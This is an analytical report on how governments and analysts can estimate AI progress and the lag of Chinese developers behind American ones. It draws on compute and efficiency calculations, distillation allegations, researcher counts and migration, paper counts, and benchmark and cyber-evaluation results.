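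If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the two terms in the sum above are not independent, and some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from buying more chips. A country that lost access to chips would also lose some of its algorithmic progress. If Millidge is right, such a country could make up more of the loss with better data.

### What analysts can know about data

When a developer publishes both N and D, anyone can multiply them to estimate the training compute. Developers often used to publish both, but they now treat their data as a trade secret and worry about lawsuits over copyrighted text. Even companies that let anyone download their models often withhold such details. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI did not disclose the training datasets of its Kimi K3 model or how many of the model's parameters are active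 at a time.

The size of a training set also predicts capability less well than it used to. Developers can use a model to write synthetic data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and a few billion well-chosen tokens may improve reasoning more than a trillion tokens of web text. For reinforcement learning, developers build or buy environments, which are pieces of software that combine a task with an automatic check of the result, such as a broken program and the tests that a repaired version must pass. A government that counted these environments would learn little unless it also knew how hard and how varied they were.

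Some spending on data is visible to outsiders. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments, and that Surge AI, a supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using suppliers' figures for partial estimates, since the developers publish almost nothing. Job advertisements for people who write and grade training problems could also help. But all these sources would miss the data that a developer's own models generate, which is probably a growing share of the total.

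### A developer with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese developers as having about a tenth of the compute of the American leaders. To see what that should mean, suppose that two developers never learn from each other but that each makes its training three times as efficient every year. The smaller one can match the leader's current model once its methods have become ten times as efficient:

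3^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The measured lag is much shorter. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the June 2026 model performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

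Much of the discrepancy arises because the calculation holds the smaller developer's compute fixed, when in reality its budget grows too. If both budgets grow 4.5-fold a year, the lag is ln 10 / (ln 3 + ln 4.5) years, or about 11 months.

| Efficiency gain per year | Lag with fixed compute | Lag if both budgets grow 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 13 months |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 11 months |
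| 10× | 1 year | 7 months |
| 50× | 7 months | 5 months |

With efficiency gains of 10× a year, the formula gives a lag of seven months without any copying, smuggling or distillation. But the compute gap may be larger than tenfold. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put it between tenfold and a hundredfold. A hundredfold gap would double every figure in the table, and Chinese developers would need a lot of such help to keep the lag within seven months.

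By the same formula, any help equivalent to doubling the smaller developer's compute shortens its lag by about three months, given that efficiency is tripling and budgets are growing.

### Published methods and better engineering

The calculation assumed that the smaller developer improves its methods as fast as the leader does. This favors the smaller developer, because finding improvements takes experiments, which require compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, with most of the rest going to experiments. But a developer can skip some experiments by learning from published papers or working out a rival's method from hints. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead, and the others identify what it did and catch up.

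Copying can explain how a smaller developer keeps pace, but it doesn't explain a shrinking lag as well, because American companies read Chinese papers too. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's focus on efficient models partly to its shortage of compute and capital. Moonshot reported that training Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor. Most estimates put the whole field's efficiency gain at least that high each year, so Moonshot was only keeping up unless it achieved this in well under a year. Epoch AI points out that the biggest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute.

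### Hidden compute

Chinese developers may have more compute than analysts estimate, because of smuggling and rental abroad. They would need a little over twice the estimated compute to cut the expected lag from 11 months to seven. Estimates of smuggling and rental are so uncertain that an error of that size is plausible.

A country can also concentrate its known chips on a few priority projects. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, argued that China could train competitive models this way despite its small share of the world's compute, though it would have less left for other companies and for serving customers. A country's total compute is therefore a poor guide to the best model it can produce.

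### Distillation

Distillation can save the developer of a "student" model a lot of compute, because the student learns from a stronger "teacher" model that is already trained. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation makes training several times as efficient across a broad set of abilities. A threefold saving would shorten the lag by about five months, more than enough to explain the difference between 11 months and seven.

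Distillation improves some abilities more than others. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a much smaller one with seven billion parameters, the smaller model scored 92.8% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 49.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. Distilled models can therefore look closer to the frontier on some benchmarks than they are in general use. Distillation also can't take a developer beyond the capability of the model being distilled, and Epoch AI expects that developers who want strong reasoning will still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

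In a September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies said the companies disguised their requests by sending them through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared bulk subscriptions among teams of developers.

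Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions in a pre-training set, but they may be enough, since about four billion suffice to distil R1. The agencies' stronger claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. American developers can count suspicious requests on their own servers, but they can't tell from those counts how much the answers improved a Chinese model. For that, the agencies would need evidence from inside the Chinese companies. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after the original R1 and so could only have contributed to later versions.

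Chinese documents confirm that the practice is widespread. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, job notices and other records. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models.

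American officials had raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

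The second view fits the numbers better, because several explanations could each account for a few months. Governments may be able to test this better if American companies limit their strongest models to internal use or selected customers. If Chinese progress comes mostly from distillation, it should then slow noticeably.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The reaction to DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 shows how easily people misread a true figure. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks, and the press widely reported a training cost of under $6 million. Many investors concluded that frontier AI no longer needed so many chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

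The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The result appears to be accurate for what it covered. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in those chip-hours at peak speed, which implies a low but believable utilisation of 17%.

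But the $5.6 million covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek said in its report. If final runs took a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, as they reportedly did at OpenAI, the full compute bill was nearer $56 million, before salaries. The three agencies call the $5.6 million misleading because it also omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek got through distillation. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. DeepSeek was efficient, but analysts who compared its final run with a rival's entire budget greatly exaggerated its efficiency.

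### From effective compute to a forecast

Cunningham and colleagues calculate from Epoch AI's data that the capabilities index rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows between twofold and tenfold a year, the index should rise by 29 to 49 points in two years. It actually rose 29 points between September 2024 and September 2026, from 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini to 166 for its GPT-6 Astra. The 6.5 comes from the same index, so this is not an independent test, but it suggests that compute can support a rough range over a few years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also find that compute trends have predictive value, but advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios and not as point estimates.

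Computing power and data are less reliable for forecasting capability to within months. An analyst who can't tell whether a training run used all of Colossus 2 or a quarter of it faces a fourfold range in compute from that alone, or about six months of progress if effective compute grows 13-fold a year. New methods can also arrive without any visible change in chips. Counting data centres could not have predicted that the first reasoning models would appear in September 2024. Since then, the frontier of the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI.

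Analysts also can't use compute to identify the cause of a speed-up unless they know how much went into each model. A rise of 14 points a year implies that effective compute is growing 8.6-fold annually. That could mean that training compute grows 4.5-fold and efficiency 1.9-fold each year, or that training compute stays constant and efficiency grows 8.6-fold. The second is a realistic possibility, since Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis of why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Even if analysts could establish that efficiency was rising faster, they would still have to find out whether the improvements came from more researchers, better data or AI systems doing the research.

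## What do researchers' numbers, movements and publications show?

A developer's methods may improve faster because more people, or better ones, are working on them. Researchers are fairly easy for outsiders to follow because they sign papers, post their careers online and change employers. These traces are good evidence of where people trained and now work, but much weaker evidence of how fast a company is progressing. AI is weakening that evidence further by taking over some of the research and a lot of the writing.

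### Ways to count researchers

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers. Analysts start from lists that exist for other purposes, and each list leaves out different people.

| List | Who is on it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading conferences | People whose papers passed peer review | Staff at companies that publish little |
| Publication databases | Anyone who has signed a paper | Jobs and degrees that produced no paper |
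| Professional networks such as LinkedIn | People who keep a public profile | Staff who stay quiet about their work, and most people in mainland China, where LinkedIn no longer runs a service |
| Job advertisements | Posts that a company wants to fill openly | People recruited privately, and whether anyone got the job |
| US work-visa applications | Foreign staff, with job title and salary | Citizens, permanent residents, and pay in shares |

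Visa applications are a source of pay data because American employers have to state the salary they are offering, and the Department of Labor publishes it. A jump in the salaries offered for one kind of job is a reasonable sign that companies are competing for that skill. But at AI companies, shares can be worth more than the salary, and press reports of pay mostly cover a few star hires.

China's lead in AI researchers can look large or small depending on who is counted. According to The Economist, the data firm Digital Science counts more active AI researchers in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined, but 47% of China's are students. Among authors at the leading AI conference, China is only slightly ahead of America. No public list covers the people who build frontier models, the group that matters most for the pace of progress.

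### Conference authors

The best-known counts of researchers use papers from NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, justified this approach in *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) by arguing that talent was easy to quantify because leading AI research was "relatively open source". It drew a random sample of 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted in 2019, traced their 675 authors through LinkedIn and personal websites, and used the country of each author's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from December 2025, with almost 4,000 authors.

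| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |

The conference grew from about 5,500 authors in 2019 to 35,000 in 2025, according to estimates scaled up from the two samples that count people once for each paper. So American institutions' number of authors more than tripled, even though their share almost halved. The label "top AI researcher" now covers about six times as many people, so it probably means less than it did.

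The Economist calculates that top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028 if the trend continues. But it says NeurIPS data may overstate China's strength, because Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion and America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive company labs. Evidence from those labs is very mixed. Of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, a list that includes marketing and design staff, 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution. On a leaked list of researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab", half were from China.

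### Staying, returning and never leaving

A government may also want to know whether researchers are carrying American methods to China. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The sample is small, so the true share who stayed could easily be anywhere from 79% to 92%. But the result is consistent with CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, which reports that nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years.

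Sheehan and Zhuang classify people by where their employer has its headquarters, so a researcher at an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed in the United States. Readers often miss this distinction. The Economist reported that 37% work for Chinese organisations, but City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* described them as "based in China".

Percentages also give everyone equal weight. An analyst who saw only that 87% had stayed would have missed the most important of the ten departures, that of Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models.

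Most researchers who left China for America years ago have stayed there, but fewer are now following them. The Economist found that 68% of the 2025 authors with a Chinese first degree had remained in China, compared with about a third in 2019. Among those who took a graduate degree abroad, the share who returned to China rose from 12% to 28%.

### DeepSeek's authors

For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications. They found past or present employers and universities for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at American ones, 31 of them for just a year. In June 2026 they published an update through the Hoover Institution that added two papers and brought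 the total to 356 authors. The share who had only been at Chinese institutions was almost unchanged, at 145 of 271 (53.5%).

This is good evidence that a Chinese company can build strong models with mostly home-trained staff. The sample is badly suited to supporting Zegart and Johnston's other conclusion, that America trains researchers and then fails to keep them. It consists of people who worked for a Chinese company, so most of those with American experience would have ended up in China even if nearly all Chinese researchers in America had stayed. To measure retention, an analyst has to start with people in America and track them over time, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

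Some of the careers in the 2025 study look wrong. The American affiliations include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Amgen and Creative Commons, a nonprofit that writes copyright licences. OpenAlex probably merged some people who share a name, which would exaggerate the team's foreign experience. The data can also understate that experience, because someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing would appear never to have left China. The Economist looked at degrees and found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had one from outside China.

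Author lists are also a poor measure of how many researchers a lab has. DeepSeek credited 197 people on its V3 paper, but 30 of them labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance. Counting every author as a researcher would overestimate the 150-person research and engineering team by almost a third.

A government could not have judged how good DeepSeek was from its researchers' academic records. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers each have at least h citations. The median h-index was 7 for DeepSeek's authors and 6 for OpenAI's o1 authors, although o1 came first and DeepSeek was catching up. Citation counts also reflect past success more than they predict future success. The median count for DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 in about a year, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own 2025 papers.

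### Hiring and departures

Researchers' movements can provide more timely evidence than their total numbers. A burst of job advertisements for one speciality shows what a company intends to do. If an AI developer suddenly recruits chip designers, for example, it may be planning its own chips, and an analyst might learn this years before any chips reach a data centre. Reuters used Chinese job notices, among other records, to document distillation. But one advertisement can stay up for months or be used to fill 20 posts, so the number of advertisements is much less informative than their content.

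Departures are harder to interpret. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes how Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, moved to Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. The move is a reason to expect Tencent to improve, since a senior researcher knows which ideas worked and which wasted compute, but it reveals little about OpenAI. If a whole team leaves at once, the company may have cancelled its project, or a rival may have offered more money. The analyst can learn more by waiting to see where the people go.

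### Travel restrictions

In May 2026 several outlets reported that China was restricting foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, reported that people doing strategically important work now needed official approval to travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* added that researchers had to surrender their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek earlier in the year. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, said the aim was to protect trade secrets.

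All three outlets were relaying one Bloomberg article that relied on unnamed people, so they are not independent confirmations, and Reuters could not immediately verify the article. China's own published rules are firmer evidence. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cites investment rules, in force since 1 July, that restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders".

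Travel limits show that a government thinks its researchers know something worth protecting. The reason could be a breakthrough, but fear of poaching is a more ordinary one. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* notes that Beijing had reportedly already advised AI executives in March 2025 against visiting the United States, because of worries about leaks, theft and poaching. The spread of these limits from DeepSeek to other companies is probably more useful to an analyst, because it suggests which developers Beijing considers important.

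The restrictions also make other measures less reliable. If researchers need permission to leave, a fall in emigration no longer shows that they prefer to stay, and foreign analysts will meet fewer of them at conferences.

### Fewer juniors, more seniors

Changes in who a company hires might show that AI is taking over research work. Toner and colleagues suggest watching for companies that lay off entry-level research engineers and recruit research scientists instead. Such a company may expect that AI will soon write and run the experiments, while people still choose which ones to run.

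Cuts to junior posts are an early signal only if managers act on what they expect. Otherwise the signal lags, as Toner and colleagues warn. A company could also cut junior posts because it is short of money or has changed strategy.

Total headcount is even harder to interpret. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the number and seniority of researchers on each team at each frontier company, excluding people who build products on existing models. Outsiders can gather some of this data from LinkedIn. Automation might reduce headcount if a few people with AI tools can do the work of many. But Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable until automation is complete, because each person directing the work can use more AI labour. A company that is automating quickly might therefore keep hiring, so a growing headcount is not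 evidence against automation.

Chan and colleagues also suggest measuring how unequally researchers perform. If AI tools greatly help the people who use them well, the gap between the best researchers and the others should widen. The proposed measures include salaries, completed goals and the compute each researcher gets, which outsiders would struggle to observe.

### Research effort without researchers

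Even a perfect headcount would miss the work that AI does. Suppose that AI does a share s of a company's research and people do the rest. Measured in unaided researchers, the total effort is then

effort = headcount / (1 − s)

A company with 1,000 researchers has the effort of 1,333 if AI does a quarter of the work, 2,000 if it does half and 10,000 if it does 90%. The error from counting only human researchers grows quickly when AI does most of the work. If AI's share rises from 80% to 90%, the effort doubles from 5,000 to 10,000, but outsiders see no change in the number of employees.

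The formula overstates AI's contribution because it treats all research work as interchangeable. If every experiment must wait for a decision from the same few people, extra AI labour adds much less. Still, two companies with equal staff could differ severalfold in research effort, and outsiders could not tell without knowing each company's s. Some companies now publish estimates of s, though they choose how to measure it.

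### Paper counts after AI

Paper counts, by contrast, now exaggerate the growth in research. Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, an open repository, before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year for eight years, then by about 40% a year for two. An analyst who used paper counts to measure research effort and compared the rates of doubling would find an acceleration factor of 3.7.

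Submissions have grown faster than the number of scientists. Boboris describes a sharp increase in submissions per author and names AI tools as one cause. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could write. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the repository's editorial advisory council, saying that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers. Moderators are also seeing more "salami" papers, which split one study into several articles. Some of the increase is surely real work that AI made faster, but a monthly total counts it together with the low-quality and split papers.

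The growth is steepest in AI, where a government would most like a reliable count. Avasthi (2026) writes that submissions to the repository's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault gives the sixfold figure for all of computer science. That is possible only if computer science made up less than a fifth of all submissions in 2024, or if other subjects shrank. Its share was well above a fifth, so Avasthi's version is more plausible.

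Rule changes make the series even harder to interpret. In late 2025 the repository stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and since October it has limited everyone to two submissions a month. Avasthi complains that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. Counting conference papers instead only partly solves the problem. NeurIPS accepts roughly a fifth to a quarter of submissions, so a surge in submissions also raises the number of accepted papers.

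### When a group stops publishing

Analysts sometimes look for missing papers instead. During the war, an absence of papers in physics journals helped to reveal a secret weapons programme. A research group may stop publishing to keep an important advance secret, but it may also stop because a rival might copy its work, its lawyers are worried about the training data, its staff are busy with a product launch, or the person who liked writing papers has left.

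When a research group stops publishing, its silence is stronger evidence of a hidden advance if groups without one rarely stop. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance that a group is concealing a major advance, and assumes that 80% of groups concealing one would stop publishing. If 40% of other groups also stop, silence raises the estimate to only about 10%. If just 10% of them stop, it raises the estimate to about 30%. These percentages are invented, but the first case resembles American frontier companies, where secrecy is normal. The second resembles a company such as DeepSeek, which was still publishing papers on its main models in April 2026.

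When a group stops publishing on a subject, it helps to check whether its members still work there. If they have left for other employers, the project has probably ended. If they have stayed and still publish on other subjects, an innocent explanation is harder to find, although a confidentiality agreement with a customer could produce the same pattern.

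## What do released models and their use reveal?

A company that stops publishing papers usually keeps selling its models, and any government with access to a model can test it. Test results are the best public evidence of what a model can do. They are weaker evidence of how fast its developer is improving, because the developer decides which models to release and when.

### One scale for many benchmarks

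Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. As a result, few benchmarks can usefully compare a model from 2022 with one from 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by linking benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. According to Epoch AI, it draws on 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, introduced the method, which fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

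score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on test A, a new one scores 80% on test B, and neither takes the other test. A third model scores 90% on A and 20% on B. If both tests' curves have a steepness of 1, the third model is 2.2 units above A's difficulty and 1.4 below B's, so B is 3.6 units harder than A. The old model is level with A's difficulty and the new model is 1.4 units above B's, so the new model is 5.0 units above the old one. Capability rose by 2.2 units from the old model to the third and by 2.8 from the third to the new one, which the raw scores alone don't show.

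The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI also adjusts the raw scores so that random guessing counts as zero and faulty questions don't lower the maximum. Part of one version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, had an error rate of 43%, for example.

A single number is a reasonable summary of a model's capabilities because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two came from different fields. But a model that improved sharply only at hacking would barely raise an average over 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI also notes that on a benchmark with a steep curve, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so a sudden jump on one test is compatible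 with steady progress.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, described in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, uses a similar curve, with human working time as the measure of difficulty. METR pays people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, to find out how long they take, and runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

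A model with a long 50% horizon can still be unreliable on short tasks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14 hours for 50% success but only one hour for 80%. After correcting a modelling error, METR estimates the 50% horizon at about 12 hours. The choice of threshold can also determine whether progress seems to be accelerating. Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50%, and on or slightly below it at 80%.

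METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released since 2024, halfway between the trend for 2024–25 and the trend for 2025 alone. The post predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute and developers could no longer scale it up so easily.

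It has become difficult to check that forecast because the tasks are becoming too easy for the models. To find a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could only say that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

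The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, a gap of 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at four months per doubling. Sixteen hours is roughly what the trend would have predicted for a model released two months after Opus 4.6, while 55 hours would have been a huge jump. The most closely watched measure of acceleration was too imprecise to distinguish between these two cases.

### What government testers do

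AISI started testing frontier models in November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from more than 30 models released up to October 2025. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed over 40%. On cyber tasks suited to an apprentice, the success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. AISI also estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months.

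AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) cut the eight-month estimate to 4.7 months. That would mean progress is 1.7 times as fast, but some of the difference comes from a change of method. The eight-month trend started in early 2023 and relied on experts' guesses at how long tasks take. The newer trend starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024, and AISI had timed people on over a third of the tasks by the time it made the new estimate. Dropping any one model moves the new estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

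Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, and AISI ran into the same problem as METR. Only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, although AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. It therefore now relies more on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack step by step. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three.

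CAISI has focused its published work on Chinese models. It downloads them and runs them on its own servers, so it doesn't have to send its test questions to the developer. To combine the results, CAISI uses a formula similar to Epoch AI's but simpler, which assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every task. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. It should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

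These tests take days or weeks, but publication can take much longer. A former State Department official who led AI diplomacy writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. By contrast, in July 2026 CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 within days.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

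On most independent tests in 2026, the best Chinese models matched American ones released four to eight months earlier. The estimated gap varies by test, even for the same model.

| Chinese model | Test | Matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
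| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI, cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | AISI, new cyber ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months |

The two-month figure deserves little weight because DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for its own report. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results and included two that DeepSeek could not have trained on. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) treats its cyber ranges as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has few ranges.

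A large gap in scores can also reflect a lag of only a few months. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in the joint assessment, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American models had just made an unusually large jump, which widened the gap. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at "The Last Ones". GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten, but that is too few attempts to establish a difference.

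Saturation has the opposite effect. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap was 10–15% over the previous year and fell to 6% in June. On an S-shaped curve, the gap in scores shrinks whenever both sides approach the top. Two models one unit apart in ability might score 50% and 73% on a hard test but 90% and 96% on an easy one.

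Kimi K3.1 Pro fits the same pattern. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap in cyber capabilities had broadly held, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model overtook GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That result alone could make the lag look almost gone, since GPT-6 Astra had scored 166 on Epoch AI's index only a month earlier.

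All these figures compare release dates, so they don't show how far Chinese models are behind the ones American companies use internally, or how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation.

### Revenue, tokens and prices

Customers' spending is harder to game than a benchmark, which is why Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark". The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, which looks like a clear acceleration.

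Most of the acceleration in the companies' combined revenue may be arithmetic, as Todd points out. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two companies start with revenues of 10 and 1 and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Only faster growth within individual companies would be evidence of acceleration. Anthropic's revenue did roughly triple in the first three months of 2026, but sales can also surge because a company finds a better product for an existing model, hires salespeople or takes customers from a rival. A chip shortage can hold revenue down while capability rises.

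The number of tokens that models process is an even looser guide. AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens for a short cyber task and 100 million for a cyber range. A customer who moved from the first kind of work to the second could use 40 times as many tokens with the same model. Developers can also raise the count by making a model reason for longer or giving it away to more people. Token counts are better evidence of how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

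Prices also need careful interpretation. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much per input token for V4 Pro as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 mini, yet CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks when comparing tasks that both models solved. A high price can suggest that a model is large. Mythos Preview's price is about five times that of earlier models, and Todd infers that it may be five times as large. If so, an unusually big training run would be a likely explanation for its results.

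Chip rental prices might be a leading indicator, because companies will pay more for a chip if the AI running on it does more valuable work. Rents had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months in early 2026. But a popular coding product or late chip deliveries could also raise rents, so governments can't tell from rents alone whether AI research automation is the cause.

CAISI also has to track the adoption of foreign models, but adoption mostly lags behind improvements in the models. Companies take months to approve and install new software, and a model can gain millions of users without getting any better if its price falls or a widely used program adds it.

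### Discoveries that nobody expected

Sometimes a model does something that no one had predicted from benchmark results. If it finds a serious flaw in software that experts had checked for years, that single case is strong evidence of how capable the model is, provided that someone else can confirm the flaw and establish how much people helped.

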